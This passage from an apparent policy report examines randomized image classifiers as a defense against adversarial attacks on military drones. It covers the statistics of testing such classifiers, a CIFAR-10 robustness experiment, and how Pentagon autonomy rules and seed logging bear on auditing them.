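A large enough sample of draws votes much as the full set of possible draws would. The sample has to do this for every altered image the attacker could submit, so the required size depends on how many there are. Let |A| be that number, let δ be the accepted chance of picking a bad sample, and let η be a safety margin between 0 and one half. The theorem requires

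t = (100/η²) × log(|A|/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fixed vote's error rate is then at most δ plus the share of inputs on which the attacker can make at least ½ − η of the draws wrong.

The formula requires a finite attack set, but that set can be very large. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take 17 values, so |A| is 17 to the power 3,072 and its natural logarithm is about 8,700. At η = 0.1, the formula requires about 87 million draws. Its constant of 100 is larger than necessary, but even a sharper standard bound requires about 440,000, which is far too many to run on each image. A short list of attacks requires far fewer. If a crew can choose among 1,000 paint schemes, the sharper bound gives about 800 draws at δ = 1%.

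The guarantee can also be loose. If a random classifier is wrong on 10% of draws under attack, the theorem with η = 0.1 only limits the fixed vote's error rate to 25% of inputs, plus δ. The theorem still shows that secrecy isn't essential when the defender can run enough votes and most draws resist any given attack.

The experiment in the paper used far fewer votes. It started from a defense that puts random filters in a network's first layer. It then trained 11 networks, each around its own fixed filters, and compared their majority vote with a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original:

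| CIFAR-10 images | 11 fixed networks | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed vote was at least as good in every row, by at most two points. But AutoAttack, which is normally stronger than 20 steps of PGD, did less damage than PGD to both systems. This suggests that the attacks weren't well suited to the defense, so all of these robust accuracies may be too high.

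### How many trials a tester needs

To show with 95% confidence that a classifier fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. A classifier that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance of passing all 299, which is just under 5%. One failure raises the requirement to 473 trials, and two raise it to 628.

It takes 2,990 trials to show separately that each of ten interchangeable models fails less than 1% of the time. Drawing a model at random for each trial would take 299, but would show only that the average failure rate of the ten is below 1%. One model could still fail almost 10% of the time if the other nine never failed, and an enemy might find the conditions in which it fails.

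Even 2,990 trials are not enough to be 95% sure that all ten models fail less than 1% of the time. If all ten really failed 1% of the time, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. Reaching that confidence for all ten at once takes about 530 trials per model, or 5,300 in total.

Each retrained model needs its own full set of trials. An army that replaced a pool of ten models every month would need 35,880 trials a year at the lower standard. At Morphence's published pace of one pool per 1,000 images, testing a pool to this standard would take about three times as many images as the pool would classify in use.

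Randomness also makes it harder to verify how a classifier handles particular inputs. Suppose a commander wants to know how the system handles 100 chosen images, including school buses, ambulances and the army's own trucks. A fixed classifier needs only 100 runs, because it gives the same answer for the same image every time. For a randomized classifier, showing that it misclassifies each image less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs per image, or 29,900 in all.

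On recorded images, 29,900 runs at a tenth of a second each take about 50 minutes. A tester can also replay the same 299 recorded flights through all ten models, so ten times the trials need not mean ten times the flying. Testing takes more work when recordings can't be reused. A drone that steers by its own classifications records different video with each model, and a red team that designs paint against each model has to paint and film each design.

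A low failure rate per draw can also mean a high one per encounter. A system that fails on 1% of independent draws has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 draws. To keep that chance below 1%, the failure rate per draw must be under about 0.05%, and showing this takes 5,962 trials without a failure.

All these counts are valid only if the test conditions are a fair sample of what the system will meet, so a military evaluator needs to test against adaptive attacks as well as run enough trials.

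### What the rules ask for

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In the 2012 version, the department wrote that testing would "ensure" this and did not mention countermeasures. Paul Scharre called the new wording a softer requirement in notes published by the think tank CNAS (2023). A finite number of trials can satisfy the new wording but not the old one.

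Other provisions bear directly on moving-target defenses:

- The armed services must test changes that they make after the first operational test, and must monitor whether later changes to the design or the environment call for more testing.
- AI in these weapons must be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing.
- Relevant personnel must be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources.
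- An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved and fall outside the scope of that approval.

The last provision is unclear about retraining. The same network retrained with the same procedure could count as the same algorithm, and a program office might seek approval for the procedure and the range of models it produces. If each replacement needed a new review, three senior officials would have to approve it before development and three before fielding, which would rule out monthly replacement. The review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, and the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so a reconnaissance drone's classifier could change without a review.

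Under the directive, the Pentagon's chief AI officer issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, its director of operational testing sets standards for testing later changes, and its research chief oversees work on minimum reliability thresholds. If the military wanted to use random draws, these offices would need to specify in their standards whether a threshold applies to each draw, each model or each encounter.

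The directive's text may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the defense secretary) to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually. According to a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, so the update was due in early September. The firm thought it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum is meant to keep fielded systems robust, steerable and controllable.

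Elsewhere the Pentagon has been trying to cut repeated reviews. Under a September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems, the services should not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a revised version in November, so details may have changed. The memo isn't about classifiers, but applying its test to them would raise the same question of whether retraining is a material change.

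Working from the laws of war, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and restrict the use of others. A weapon that draws its classifier at random wouldn't necessarily fall under such a ban, because the recommendation concerns a weapon's effects, and a random step inside the software doesn't by itself make those unpredictable. A randomized classifier that labels school buses correctly on 99.99% of draws is more predictable in that sense than a fixed one that nobody has tested on buses.

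### Known odds and logged draws

Defenders of randomness can answer much of the concern about auditing. If the designers give reviewers the odds of choosing each model, the reviewers can calculate the system's expected error rate from each model's tested error rate. If the system also records each draw, an investigator can rerun the same model on the same image with the same noise and get the same answer. A software random number generator produces its sequence from a short seed, so the system can log the seed instead of all the random numbers. A separate 16-byte seed for each frame at 30 frames a second takes less than two megabytes an hour. The images take far more space, but an investigator would need those for a fixed classifier too.

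The log also lets an auditor check that the system followed its declared odds. Coast Guard crews who doubted their patrol schedule tried to judge this from memory. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a similar Pentagon rule, in force since September 2026, that requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The rule doesn't cover classifiers in weapons, but adding a record of random draws would be a small extension.

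An attack drone destroys its own log when it hits. It could transmit the log as it flies, but jamming would interrupt that and a radio signal could reveal its position. The depot could instead load a different secret seed into each drone and keep a copy of each seed. An enemy who recovered a drone intact could work out that drone's random draws but no other's. Investigators would still need the images, and a drone that flies without an operator link may never have sent them.
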